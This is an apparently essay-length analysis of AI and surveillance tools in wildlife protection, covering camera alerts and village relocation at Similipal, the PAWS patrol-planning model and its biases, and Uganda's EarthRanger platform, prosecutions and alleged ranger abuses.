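Two forest guards were killed at Similipal in 2023. Gowda told The Hindu that poachers killed them, and that the poachers his staff meet always carry a loaded gun. After the deaths, the forest guards' association went on strike for better safety. Mongabay-India's *Two recent forest guard deaths in Asia's second largest biosphere reserve* (2023) reports that as many as 600 contract workers left the reserve, more than 100 guards stopped fieldwork and the police had to help with patrols. One guard told the outlet that a colleague might have lived if there had been a vehicle to take him to hospital. Camera alerts don't solve the lack of vehicles, but they can tell a patrol roughly where armed people are. Gowda said that staff previously had no idea when poachers had entered.

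The cameras also seem to help staff catch large groups. SAWEN's *9 poachers held with firearms, sambar meat in Odisha's Similipal* describes a night when an ordinary patrol met about 40 hunters in the reserve's Jenabil range. The patrol arrested nine, with nine guns and 30 kilograms of sambar meat, and the rest escaped in the dark. By most accounts, all 39 members of a similar group surrendered after a camera alert in February 2026, and staff registered that case in the same range. Two incidents are not a controlled comparison, but the difference is what one would expect if early warning gave staff time to surround people.

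Helping the department can be dangerous for villagers too. In 2025, three men on bail after being arrested for poaching at Similipal allegedly attacked a man who had been on the team that caught them. According to OrissaPOST, he reached the district hospital in critical condition.

Some hunters at Similipal kill elephants, and staff have not always reported it. Investigators whose report is in the Orissa High Court's records confirmed seven elephant deaths and concluded that poachers were most likely responsible for all of them. They also found that some field staff had known about deaths and destroyed the evidence. At least six of the deaths might have stayed hidden without local informers and two conservationists from the district. These findings are a reason to want monitoring that does not depend on guards' willingness to report, and to have someone outside the department check its claims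 about poaching.

### Customary hunting and lawful gathering

Some of the hunting at Similipal is customary rather than the work of gangs. The Wire describes a hunt each April in which thousands of people from the area's tribes would enter the forest with bows and arrows and kill birds and small animals for a feast. Officials have tried to end it by explaining what it does to the forest. The Forest Rights Act excludes hunting, so custom is no defence in law. Thousands of hunters can also do serious damage, even with bows.

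Still, a communal hunt for a feast is different from killing an elephant for its tusks. The 39 people who surrendered in February 2026 came from several villages and had nine guns between them, and most of their other weapons were bows. This looks more like a communal hunt than an expedition for tiger skins, although the reports don't establish which it was. News outlets called them all armed poachers in their headlines. Each of them counts the same as a professional ivory hunter in an arrest total, and the operator decides whether the response should also be the same.

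Villagers may also be avoiding parts of the forest they are entitled to use. According to C4S Courses' *AI Driven Anti Poaching Operations*, fear of unjustified arrest deters people from lawfully collecting firewood. Legacy IAS's *AI-enabled cameras in Similipal Tiger Reserve send poaching plummeting* also mentions an effect on tribal forest users and adds that the department is looking for ways to give them safer access. Both are study notes for exam candidates, apparently based on The Hindu's article, so they can't be counted as two independent sources. The fear is plausible given what Simlai heard at Corbett, but nobody appears to have done comparable fieldwork at Similipal since the AI cameras were installed.

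### Relocation from tiger reserves

In the invented example, an alert was poor evidence of hunting because so many other people used the forest. If the state moves their villages out of a reserve's core, most of those people will disappear from the pictures, a much larger share of the alerts will show someone breaking the law, and the cameras will look more accurate. A system's accuracy therefore depends partly on who is still allowed to live in the reserve. This may not be anyone's reason for moving villages, and relocation in India began long before AI cameras.

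On 19 June 2024, the National Tiger Conservation Authority wrote to the governments of states with tigers that village relocation was very slow, which it called a grave concern for tiger conservation. It asked them to prioritise relocation and set timelines. By its count, 591 villages with 64,801 families remained in the core areas of India's tiger reserves, and 257 villages with 25,007 families had moved since the national tiger programme began. The letter cited the wildlife law and the guidelines on voluntary relocation but not the Forest Rights Act, according to the *Summary of key developments till date since NTCA ordered relocation*.

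Forest rights groups demanded that the authority withdraw the order. One dispute is over the wildlife law's requirement that core areas be kept "inviolate". The campaigners point out that the same provision requires this to be done "without affecting the rights of the Scheduled Tribes or such other forest dwellers". They also accuse the authority of undercounting the people at risk. The University of Arizona's *The Contradiction of Conservation* (2025) puts the number facing displacement at about 600,000, which would mean an average of more than nine people in each family the authority counted.

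The authority replied in February 2025 that the objections had no merit because relocation was purely voluntary. A day earlier, it had told state wildlife wardens and reserve directors to make sure that moves were voluntary and that village assemblies gave informed consent. The Ministry of Tribal Affairs had already asked every state to report, village by village, which claims it had recognised or rejected and whether it had obtained that consent. The law is fairly protective on paper, but it is less clear whether people agree freely when the department that wants them to leave also controls the roads, the gates and the use of the forest.

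Munda and Khadia families are among those who have left Similipal. Mongabay-India's *Relocation of tribal people living around Similipal Tiger Reserve forceful, claim locals* (2020) found that people who had signed papers agreeing to move could not explain them. A 60-year-old man said that his people were neither hunters nor thieves. He said he had told officials about a dead elephant in the forest a few weeks earlier, although he could have sold its tusks.

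The Munda of Jamunagarh, whose village the authorities moved in 2015, told the University of Arizona's researchers, who openly side with them, about intimidation and pressure. In February 2025 the villagers petitioned the Ministry of Tribal Affairs, complaining of evictions without consent in 2015 and 2022. They also said that reserve staff were keeping them out of forest where they held recognised community rights, and had put enclosures around their sacred graves. Two weeks later the ministry asked Odisha to give the village assembly the access that the Act grants and to review both evictions. If the villagers do hold those rights, a camera in that forest could report people as intruders on land that the state has already recognised as theirs to use.

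### The allegation from Bakua

Two villages, Kabatghai and Bakua (also spelled Bakhua), remain in the core, and community leaders told the University of Arizona's researchers that life there was like an "open jail". On 24 April 2025, the Odisha forest department issued a notification to create a national park of 84,570 acres (about 342 square kilometres). According to Karvaan India's *Adivasi Women Allege Assault by Forest Guards Inside Similipal Tiger Reserve*, the notification was meant to extinguish the rights of Bakua and several other villages. Activists call it illegal. The Forest Rights Act applies in national parks too, so creating one should not by itself end the rights the Act protects.

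On 16 June 2025, women of the Ho people were bringing roofing sheets home to Bakua by truck before the monsoon. Forest guards at a check gate refused to let the truck through, although the women said they could not carry the sheets eight kilometres in the rain. The women allege that the guards then insulted and assaulted them and tore off their clothes. The next day, the reserve's administration called the villagers "assailants" and "encroachers" in a police complaint. According to Karvaan India, armed forest staff and police raided the village at about 12:30 a.m. on 21 June to arrest men who lead the community, and the men hid in the forest.

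The main source for this account is the Community Network Against Protected Areas, a coalition of forest rights groups. Indigenous Peoples Rights International's *IPRI Condemns Criminalization and Violence Against Indigenous Peoples in Odisha* (2025) relies on its documentation, and The Siasat Daily's *Outrage after forest officials assault Adivasi women in Similipal Tiger Reserve* reports its demand for an inquiry. Karvaan India also telephoned villagers, who repeated the allegation. No independent investigation appears to have tested it. Villagers said that officials kept journalists out of Bakua in the days after the incident, which would have made checking harder. An official report in the Orissa High Court had rejected an earlier complaint from the village, in which a widow accused forest staff of misconduct after her husband's death in December 2022.

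None of the sources found links the alleged assault or the midnight raid to the AI cameras. The guards met the women at a gate, and there is no sign that a photograph led staff to the men's homes. But the cameras could still affect people labelled "encroachers". A TrailGuard camera on the path to Bakua would send the same alert for a woman carrying a roofing sheet as for a man carrying a gun. The official reading the alert could tell them apart, but might still treat the woman as an offender if the reserve's position is that her village should not be there.

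## PAWS: predicting where people will poach

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) is software that predicts where in a park rangers are likely to find snares, the wire loops that hunters set to trap animals, and then plans patrols. Yang, Ford and colleagues proposed the system in 2014 in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*, and Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at Harvard University, has led the work since then. The designers wrote their objective down as a formula. The forest department at Similipal, by contrast, has never published exactly what it wants its cameras to achieve, so outsiders have to infer it from press notes and arrest totals.

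Rangers need a way to choose where to patrol. When Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia tested PAWS, it had 72 rangers for 4,300 square kilometres, or about 60 square kilometres each. Poaching had already wiped out the sanctuary's tigers, the last of which was seen in 2007.

### From patrol records to predictions

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes the system from data to field test. The researchers divided Srepok and two Ugandan parks, Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth, into one-square-kilometre cells. Each cell has about 20 features, including slope, forest cover, animal density and the distance to rivers, roads and villages.

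The training data come from rangers, who carry GPS devices on patrol and record what they find. The parks store these records in SMART, a widely used program for managing protected areas. For each cell and each three-month period, Xu and colleagues calculated how far rangers had travelled there. They labelled the cell 1 if the rangers had recorded any sign of poaching, such as a snare, a cartridge or a dead animal, and 0 otherwise, so the label does not show how many signs the rangers found.

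A 1 is reliable, because a ranger who finds a snare knows that someone set it. A 0 may only mean that the ranger walked past the snare or hardly visited the cell. Xu and colleagues therefore trained several versions of the model, each of which keeps all the 1s but ignores the 0s from cells where rangers covered less than a certain distance. The system then combines the versions into one prediction, which depends on how much the rangers plan to patrol.

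On past data, the predictions were useful but far from perfect. Given one cell where rangers found signs of poaching and one where they did not, the version of the model that Xu and colleagues preferred would rank the first higher about 70% of the time at Murchison Falls, 72% at Queen Elizabeth and 78% at Srepok, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The patrol objective

The planner divides a limited amount of patrolling among the cells. It scores each cell with this formula:

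$$U_v(c_v) = g_v(c_v)\,\bigl(1 - \beta\,\nu_v(c_v)\bigr)$$

Here *v* is a cell and *c_v* is the effort rangers put into patrolling it. *g_v(c_v)* is the predicted probability that they will find signs of poaching with that much effort, and *ν_v(c_v)* is how uncertain that prediction is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers choose β, also between 0 and 1, to set how much uncertainty lowers *U_v(c_v)*, the value of patrolling the cell.

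The planner searches for the patrols that maximize the sum of these values over all cells. The number and length of the patrols limit the total effort, and every route has to start and end at a patrol post. Rangers can follow the routes or plan their own from the risk map, according to Microsoft's *Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS)*.

Suppose one cell has a 40% chance of a find and an uncertainty of 0.5, while another has a 30% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 for the same effort. If β is 0, the first cell scores higher, 0.40 to 0.30. If β is 1, the second scores higher, 0.27 to 0.20. Xu and colleagues included the penalty because they thought rangers would want patrols that were more certain to find snares.

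They report that accounting for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it in the field, by comparing plans made with and without the penalty and scoring both with the formula that includes it. A plan designed for that formula will naturally score higher on it than a plan designed for a different one.

### Hunters who respond to patrols

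Poachers can learn where rangers go and avoid those places. *PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) accounts for this with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The rangers commit to a set of routes and a probability of walking each one. *PAWS* assumes the poacher knows the probabilities, but not which route the rangers will take on a given day. Researchers call such games "green security games" when they concern wildlife, forests or fisheries.

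A small example shows why it helps to randomise patrols. Suppose a park has a rich cell, where a successful hunt is worth 3, and a poor cell, where it is worth 1. The rangers can guard only one cell at a time, and a hunter who picks the guarded cell gets nothing. If the rangers always guard the rich cell, the hunter goes to the poor one and gains 1. If they guard the rich cell three-quarters of the time and the poor cell the rest, the hunter can expect only 0.75 in either cell.

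Real hunters do not calculate this precisely. Fang and colleagues therefore used a model in which hunters are more likely to choose a cell with a larger reward, a smaller penalty and a lower chance of meeting a patrol. The software can learn the weight of each factor from data. A cell's reward depends on its animal density. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the hunter gains counts as an equal loss to the rangers.

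Xu and colleagues simplified the game by giving each cell its own poacher, who either sets snares there or doesn't, and giving the rangers a payoff of 1 for every attack they thwart. The simplified game leaves out poachers who respond to patrols by moving to the next cell, although studies of parks have found that patrols can push poaching into neighbouring areas.

### The field tests

Tambe's group first tried PAWS for three days at Queen Elizabeth in 2014. One suggested route crossed a body of water, so the patrol had to walk around it. The group then worked with two conservation organisations, Panthera and Rimba, in a Malaysian forest, and redesigned the software so that its routes followed ridges and streams, which animals, hunters and rangers all use.

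Rangers in Malaysia found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre over 130 kilometres of PAWS patrols, compared with 0.57 on earlier patrols. Fang and colleagues admit that the comparison is unfair because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers. Some of the signs, such as a cigarette lighter and marks on trees, show that people had been there but not that they had been hunting.

Two more tests followed at Queen Elizabeth. In the first, rangers went to two predicted hotspots that they had rarely patrolled. They found more signs of poaching than the historical average, but the test had no control group, and Xu and colleagues call it inconclusive. The second test ran for eight months in 27 areas that the model rated as high or low threat, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview by the designers.

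The tests at Murchison Falls (November 2017 to March 2018) and Srepok (from December 2018) were better designed. Xu and colleagues picked areas that rangers had seldom visited, sorted them into high, medium and low predicted risk, and did not tell the rangers which group each area was in. The table adds up the results from both rounds at Murchison Falls and shows those from the first round at Srepok.

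| Park | Predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with signs of poaching | Effort per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | High | 54 | 23 (43%) | 5.0 km |
| Murchison Falls | Medium | 55 | 12 (22%) | 2.1 km |
| Murchison Falls | Low | 23 | 3 (13%) | 2.5 km |
| Srepok | High | 42 | 14 (33%) | 2.5 km |
| Srepok | Medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 2.8 km |
| Srepok | Low | 36 | 0 | 2.3 km |

The evidence from Srepok is stronger. At Murchison Falls, rangers walked about twice as far in each high-risk cell as in the others, which gave them more chances to find something. Their rate of finds per kilometre was slightly higher in the medium-risk cells than in the high-risk ones, though that comparison is also imperfect because a cell counts only once however many snares it holds. At Srepok, rangers put similar effort into all three risk groups, and the differences in finds were still large. A second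 round there gave similar results, with signs of poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and no low-risk cells.

The Srepok rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, up from the usual 200 or 300. Crediting the whole increase to PAWS would be a mistake. The rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but only 19 cells in the test areas had finds over two months, so many of the finds must have been outside those areas. Xu and colleagues also warn against comparing results with historical averages, because a park's resources change. Srepok, for example, had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016.

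These tests show that the model can distinguish riskier places from safer ones. They did not cover the route planner or measure whether poaching fell or animal numbers rose.

### Later deployments and successors

In 2019 the designers planned to bring PAWS to 800 parks by building it into SMART. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *SMART Technology Transforms Conservation* announced a trial version of the patrol-planning tool in 2021, as part of SMART 7. By then more than 1,000 sites had SMART's record-keeping program, but that figure doesn't show how many used PAWS. An account by SMART describes a field visit to the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize, which posed a new problem for the designers because hunters there use guns instead of snares and much of the crime is illegal logging. There appears to be no public evidence that any park was using PAWS routinely in 2025 or 2026.

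Kong, Wang and colleagues in Tambe's group built a successor to PAWS called WILDFLOW, described in *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025). In tests on past records from the two Ugandan parks, it beat the best alternative by an average of 7% and 10% on a standard measure of accuracy. A simple statistical model often did about as well as more complex ones, which Kong and colleagues attribute to scarce, noisy data. They planned field pilots at Murchison Falls and at Cross River National Park in Nigeria. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025), from the same group, adds a generative model of poachers' behaviour to the patrol game.

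Other researchers now use the game as a test problem for general algorithms. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses a simulated version of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, with 23 patrol schedules and 23 places a poacher might strike. The algorithm has to use where the simulated poachers go to infer what they value. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) uses a similar game built from data on where animals live. Neither paper involves rangers or hunters in a real park.

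### How patrols shape the next prediction

Rangers can only record what they find in places they visit, so a model trained on patrol data can be wrong even if every entry is correct. Suppose hunters set ten snares a month in each of two cells, one next to a patrol post and one far from it. Rangers walk eight kilometres a month in the near cell and two in the far one, and they find 5% of a cell's snares per kilometre. They will find four snares in the near cell and one in the far cell. A model that treats finds as a measure of snaring would rate the near cell as four times as dangerous.

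If the planner responds by sending all ten kilometres of patrolling to the near cell, rangers will find five snares there and none in the far cell, because they no longer patrol it. The new records appear to confirm the prediction. The total is still five snares a month, so a manager who looks only at the total won't notice anything wrong. Hunters in the far cell go undisturbed, and the people who live around the near cell encounter all the patrols. Inspectors who choose factories from records of past violations face the same problem.

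One remedy is to correct for effort. In the example, rangers found half a snare per kilometre in both cells, so the difference disappears. PAWS makes a similar correction by ignoring unreliable 0s and tying its predictions to planned effort. Kong and colleagues go further by estimating separately whether poaching occurs and whether rangers would detect it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cell contains snares, and rangers have a 20% chance of finding them on each visit if they are there. They then have a 10% chance of finding snares in one visit and about a 30% chance in four, although the risk of poaching is the same.

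The correction cannot produce a rate for a cell that nobody has visited, and large parts of the three parks that Xu and colleagues studied had never been patrolled. The penalty for uncertainty can also bring the bias back. If both cells have a predicted chance of 30%, but the uncertainty is 0.1 in the well-patrolled cell and 0.5 in the other, then with β set to 1 they score 0.27 and 0.15, and the planner will favour the well-patrolled cell. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty means less patrolling where uncertainty is greater, and suggest that managers could also use the uncertainty map to decide where to collect more data.

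Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2020), in *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, take the opposite approach and reward exploration. Their algorithm, LIZARD, adds a bonus to each cell's estimated value. In its basic form the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3\log t}{2n}}$$

where *t* is the number of rounds of patrolling so far and *n* is the number of times rangers have tried a given level of effort in that cell. After 100 rounds, a cell with 90 visits gets a bonus of about 0.28, while a cell with 10 visits gets 0.83. A cell that rangers have neglected can therefore come out ahead even if its record looks poor. The algorithm also draws on results from similar cells, so it does not have to learn about each one from scratch.

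When rangers explore, they may spend a day somewhere with no snares while animals die elsewhere. The designers first considered sending patrols only to gather information, but conservation experts told them that rangers did not have the time. LIZARD tries to gather information and find snares at once. After 500 rounds of a simulation built from Srepok data, with 25 cells and one team, it had closed 93% of the gap between a fixed plan based on past records and the best possible plan. With 100 cells and ten teams, it closed 72%. Xu, Bondi and colleagues did not test it in a park.

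Both remedies improve the estimate of where the snares are, but neither changes what the planner maximises. LIZARD's reward still comes from detected attacks.

### What the formula leaves out

The objective counts only the poaching that rangers find, so it leaves out any that patrols prevent. If regular patrols persuaded everyone to stop setting snares in a cell, rangers would find nothing there, and the cell would contribute nothing to the objective. PAWS does use past patrol effort as an input, so its predictions can reflect deterrence. But a planner that follows the objective could still move patrols away from the places where they work best.

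The formula also treats snares set for food the same as snares set for trade. Both kinds of hunting occur around the parks where Tambe's group worked. Near Queen Elizabeth National Park, some illegal hunters are local people who want meat to eat or to sell for school fees, according to The Express Tribune. *Expand or better manage protected areas* (2025), which models extinction risk, treats snaring for food separately from poaching for profit because the two groups may respond differently to enforcement.

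When rangers only remove snares, it seems reasonable to count every snare equally, whatever the motive for setting it, because a snare that a family sets for a pig may kill a leopard. Motive matters much more once a person faces a fine or prison. It also matters for choosing a remedy, because a family that hunts out of hunger may need another source of food more than it needs a patrol. *A Wrinkle in Space-Time* (Dilkina, 2026) applied machine learning to maps made with participants' help and found that food insecurity helped explain where particular stages of the illegal pangolin trade in Cameroon take place. The features that Xu and colleagues list for PAWS don't include food insecurity, although they do include distance to villages.

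The formula has no term for burdens on residents. If two patrol plans would find the same number of poached cells with the same certainty, they get the same score, even if one sends rangers past people's homes every day and the other does not. The zero-sum game goes further by counting a hunter's gain only as a loss to the rangers, so the food a family gets from hunting has no value of its own. The ethics statement in *Dual-Mandate Patrols* discusses whether poachers could exploit the algorithm and whether it might replace rangers, but does not mention people who live near the parks.

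Those people would also find it hard to challenge a prediction. Anyone can read the formula, but Kong and colleagues left their risk maps out of the paper for security reasons, which is sensible because a published map would tell hunters where to go. Without the maps, though, villagers cannot find out whether the software has marked the forest beside them as high risk, or point out that the records behind the rating are biased.

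### Finding snares without arresting people

The designers could reply that their objective concerns snares, and that a ranger can remove a snare without arresting anyone. They don't seem to have made this argument explicitly, but some of their work supports it. Xu and colleagues describe the goal as removing as many snares as possible, and *Dual-Mandate Patrols* presents the software as an aid for finding them. PAWS had led to no arrests by June 2016, according to National Geographic (2016), although the trials up to then had been small. In the first month at Srepok, rangers saw three groups of poachers and caught none.

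Charles Emogor, an ecologist who works with Tambe and co-authored the WILDFLOW paper, comes closest to stating the reply. In *How can we … use machine learning to enhance anti-poaching measures?*, Emogor (2025) wants patrols to deter hunting before it happens, partly so that local people are not arrested and their families do not suffer. He grew up near Cross River National Park and has given hunters in Nigeria 120 GPS devices to carry while hunting. He plans to use the data to estimate how much meat and income they would lose if patrols became more effective, and to give the results to policymakers. The PAWS formula omits this loss, and reporting it separately would not change how the planner scores a patrol.

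The project also creates a new risk that the hunters' own data could lead patrols to them. Emogor is collecting their tracks to learn how they respond to rangers, while also building models to guide ranger patrols. He says the hunters have been open to taking part, but he does not explain what would protect them from this risk.

PAWS does not require arrests, as the reply says, but Xu and colleagues also write that rangers in these parks "arrest any poacher they encounter". If the software sends rangers to places where people are hunting, they will probably find more hunters as well as more snares. The park authority's policy determines whether rangers arrest a man they find checking his snares or only take the snares. In Uganda, where Tambe's group did much of its testing, the authority enforces the law against people as well as removing their snares.

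## Uganda's parks: tracking data, arrests and the wildlife court

The Uganda Wildlife Authority runs both Ugandan parks where Tambe's group tested PAWS. It has since adopted EarthRanger, free software that shows animals, rangers and vehicles on one live map and records where they have been. In February 2026 a ranger used those records as evidence in a trial.

The authority has good reason to want better information. Murchison Falls, the country's largest national park, had more than 16,000 elephants in the 1970s and fewer than 500 by 2000, according to Global Conservation's *GC Impact Report 2024-25*. The nonprofit, which helps pay for the park's protection, also says that a third of the area's elephants have had snare injuries and that rangers remove more than 12 tonnes of snares a year.

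### What EarthRanger does

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, develops EarthRanger. More than 500 sites in 70 countries were using the platform when Wall, Lefcourt and colleagues (2024) described it in *EarthRanger*. *The tech inside Uganda's militarised conservation state* (Oluka, Schramski and Ngwenya, 2026), an investigation for the South African outlet Oxpeckers, gives the fullest account of its use in Uganda. EarthRanger's map there combines data from GPS collars on lions and elephants, rangers' smartphones, drones, hidden camera traps and sound sensors. At Murchison Falls, drones fly at least four patrols a day.

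Staff can set rules that make the software send an alert. For a geofence, they draw a line on the map and choose which tracked animals, vehicles or patrols it applies to. *Geofence Analyzers*, a page of EarthRanger's user manual, gives the example of one line around a village and another two kilometres further out. An elephant that crosses the outer line triggers an amber warning, and one that crosses the inner line triggers a red one. A proximity alert is sent when, for example, an elephant comes within a set number of metres of a village. Another rule reports a collar that has stopped moving, which may mean the animal is dead.

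Collars report their position only at intervals, so the software estimates when an elephant crossed the boundary by assuming it walked in a straight line at a steady speed. If the elephant was one kilometre outside the boundary at noon and three kilometres inside it at two o'clock, the estimated crossing time would be 12:30. That is good enough for warning a village, but a court should ask whether a position was measured or estimated.

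Oluka and colleagues write that these alerts are designed to intercept poachers, but hunters don't wear collars, so they don't set off a geofence when they enter the park. A hunter appears on the map only if a ranger reports him or a camera, drone or other sensor detects him. An alert can still lead rangers to him indirectly, if they check on a motionless collar and find him beside a dead elephant.

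None of this requires AI in the sense of a model trained on data. The rules compare positions with lines and distances, and EarthRanger's manual lists a few that use statistical tests of speed. In *The rising tide of conservation technology*, Lynam, Cronin and colleagues (2025) treat image-recognition programs, including Fergus's Conservation AI, as separate tools. Cameras that run such programs could send detections to the map, but Oluka and colleagues do not report any in Uganda that do. The clearest use of AI at Murchison Falls is counting elephants, hippos and buffalo in aerial photographs.

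EarthRanger also has an add-on, Ecoscope, that turns stored records into maps of patrols and incidents. ZAM, a magazine about Africa that published its own version of the investigation, warns that park staff could use Ecoscope to profile groups of people and pick "hot spots" for heavier policing. Like the records behind PAWS, these maps would be biased towards heavily patrolled places.

### Who sees the map and who paid for it

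Each park that uses EarthRanger has a command centre that sends information to a hub at the authority's headquarters in Kampala. According to Global Conservation, the centres at Murchison Falls, Queen Elizabeth and Kidepo Valley also house the intelligence, investigation and prosecution departments. The one at Murchison Falls has a police station, cells and an armoury, and National Geographic describes surveillance screens and cells under one roof. A record can therefore pass from the screen to a prosecutor within the same building. Villagers may get a warning about an elephant, but there is no sign that they can see the information about them on the EarthRanger map.

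The Allen Institute donated the system in 2021, through the Uganda Conservation Foundation and a programme that monitors elephant killing under CITES, the treaty on wildlife trade. IUCN SOS's *Country Brief* (2021) describes it as part of an emergency response to increased poaching during the COVID-19 pandemic. The authority first used it at Murchison Falls, then extended it to Queen Elizabeth, Kidepo Valley and the Pian Upe reserve. It plans to add four more parks when it has the money, for a total of seven of the country's ten national parks. Annet Tuheisomwe, the authority's head of prosecution, told Oluka and colleagues that EarthRanger was now "our main tool". Other systems, including SMART, are supposed to feed into it.

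The software is free, but the radio towers, drones and command centres used with it are not, and foreign donors have paid for much of this infrastructure. The total is hard to establish. Oluka and colleagues report nearly $110 million from American governmental and private sources between 2013 and 2025, of which "significant amounts" went to conservation and surveillance in the parks. ZAM reports more than $100 million for the Ugandan government between 2020 and 2025 and calls it surveillance funding. The same reporters worked on both versions, so the second figure does not confirm the first.

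A letter from the US Department of the Interior lists $2.7 million between January 2024 and August 2025 for programmes involving, among other things, surveillance technology, drones, AI tools or security contractors. About $2.1 million of this paid for digital evidence specialists to work on trafficking cases. Britain built an armoury at Queen Elizabeth National Park, and the European Union built ranger outposts. The United States froze foreign aid in early 2025 (Pulitzer Center, *From Spy Tech to Army in the Parks*, 2026). In January 2026 the Ugandan government asked parliament for $2.6 million of its own money for another helicopter.

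### The elephant trial

Uganda has a court in Kampala that specialises in wildlife crime. On 12 February 2026 it heard a case against five people accused of entering a protected area without permission, killing a young elephant and transferring a protected wildlife specimen. Gift Kusemererwa, a ranger from Murchison Falls, entered coordinates from EarthRanger into a laptop that the court provided. She used them to show that the suspects had been at the scene at the date and time on the charge sheet.

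Oluka and colleagues do not say which device recorded the coordinates. The suspects are unlikely to have been carrying trackers, so the coordinates probably came from a ranger's phone, a camera or a drone. If so, a witness or a picture would still have to place the suspects near that device. Their lawyers could reasonably ask who identified them, when the ranger made the record and whether anyone could have changed it. Lynam, who works on EarthRanger, and colleagues acknowledge that faulty hardware and data-entry mistakes can make the platform's information unreliable.

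Even a perfect record of where the suspects were would not prove that they killed the elephant. Forensic evidence has limits too. allAfrica's *Uganda's UN-Supported Wildlife Forensics Lab Turns Ivory Seizures Into Convictions* (2026) describes how DNA tests confirmed that the contents of a package bound for Cairo came from an elephant. Such tests cannot show who knew what was in the package.

Coordinates are much stronger evidence of illegal entry, because being inside the boundary without permission is nearly the whole offence. The main remaining question is whether the map shows the boundary correctly. The trial was still going on in mid-April, and no verdict appears to be public.

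### What conviction rates cannot show

The court had disposed of more than 2,500 cases since May 2017, with at least 600 convictions. The 24% these figures imply is not a reliable conviction rate, because 600 is a minimum and it is unclear whether all 2,500 cases concerned wildlife. ZAM describes them as poaching cases, but the Judiciary of Uganda's *CauseList* (2026) for one week in August shows that the court also tries people for stealing electricity, dealing in unlicensed drugs and selling badly labelled toilet paper.

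Tuheisomwe told Oluka and colleagues that the authority succeeds in more than 80% of cases in which it uses EarthRanger evidence. She may be right, but she gave neither the number of cases nor the success rate in similar cases without that evidence. Prosecutors may have EarthRanger records mostly when their case is already strong, for instance because rangers caught someone carrying meat. The success rate would then include convictions that prosecutors would have won without EarthRanger.

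A success rate also doesn't show who the defendants are. Suppose one park prosecutes 100 villagers for crossing its boundary and convicts 80, while another prosecutes ten ivory traffickers and convicts eight. Both parks have an 80% success rate, but they are pursuing very different aims.

Illegal entry is a common charge. On 18 August 2026, all ten cases on one magistrate's list included it, and in five it was the only charge listed. None included a charge of killing an animal. The three entries that name a place refer to Mount Elgon National Park and Kabwoya Wildlife Reserve, where the authority does not report using EarthRanger, so they illustrate the court's work but not the software's effects. The Judiciary of Uganda's *CauseList* (2026) for a week in June lists a man accused of planting maize and beans in Mount Elgon and people accused of possessing elephant tusks.

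Conviction counts also don't show differences in punishment. Moses Olinga, who manages the International Fund for Animal Welfare's work in Uganda, told ZAM that a trafficker can pay 50 million shillings (about $13,000) and go free with his network intact. A villager caught with a piece of bushmeat can "in theory" get several years in prison. ZAM blames corruption and says that major traffickers routinely escape prison through plea bargains and fines. It offers no sentencing data, so how often this happens is unclear. But if Olinga is right, more efficient prosecution could send more poor people to prison while doing little to stop the ivory trade.

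### The arrest of Charles Oyaka

Charles Oyaka, a 20-year-old from Luwora, a village near Murchison Falls, told Oluka and colleagues that three rangers arrested him on 19 December 2025 while he was grazing cattle. He said he was on his family's land, but the rangers said he had encroached on the park. He said they took him to a post near the River Ayago and beat him badly. By his account, he spent the night at another post in a room so crowded that he and five other detainees took turns sleeping. He said there was another beating before the rangers took the detainees to the police in Masindi, and that one detainee fainted.

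A court in Masindi released him for lack of evidence, according to his father, Martin Okello. Okello said a clerk then held back the release papers until he paid a bribe of 500,000 shillings, about $135. The family is now afraid to work in their garden in case rangers mistake them for intruders.

No independent inquiry appears to have tested these serious allegations. The authority's published replies do not address the alleged beatings. No source shows that an EarthRanger alert led to the arrest, and three rangers on patrol could have come across a herder without one. A court in Masindi released Oyaka, so his case would not normally appear in the Kampala court's figures.

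EarthRanger might, however, help establish what happened. If the rangers were carrying tracked phones, their routes could show where they met Oyaka and which posts they took him to. The same kind of record that Kusemererwa used against five suspects could support or undermine a complaint against rangers. But the authority holds the records, and there is no sign that anyone has asked it to release them.

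Ben Okello, a local councillor who is not related to the family, said that arrests had risen since the authority stepped up surveillance. If they did rise, technology is only one possible cause. Murchison Falls also gained 11 ranger posts, and its rangers arrested more than 460 people in 2022, according to Global Conservation. The councillor said residents complained most about brutality and about the decision to try all wildlife cases in one court, which makes it hard for families to follow a relative's trial. Many were threatening to block roads and stop selling food to the authority's staff.

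ZAM also cites a 2025 Al Jazeera documentary, *Death in the Park*, about claims that rangers at Murchison Falls shot dead dozens of residents and hid the evidence. ZAM does not link the alleged killings to EarthRanger.

### The authority's replies

Bashir Hangi, the authority's spokesman, said that its drones stay inside park boundaries and that spying on communities is "not our work". Tuheisomwe was more cautious, saying that if devices do capture something outside a park, staff treat it as confidential, and that only people committing crimes need to worry. Margaret Kasumba, who heads law enforcement, conceded that the authority had not yet done enough to explain the technology to residents.

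Hangi's assurance does not settle a case like Oyaka's, in which the two sides disagree about whether he was in the park. Release by a court is also little comfort to an innocent person whom rangers have already beaten.

Hangi's argument about armed threats is stronger. He said that people who want ivory come with guns and that several parks lie on borders that rebel groups could cross. He also said that armed people had tried to enter from South Sudan near Kidepo Valley and that his staff and the army had stopped them. This is a good argument for well-equipped patrols, but it doesn't justify treating a herder like an armed gang.

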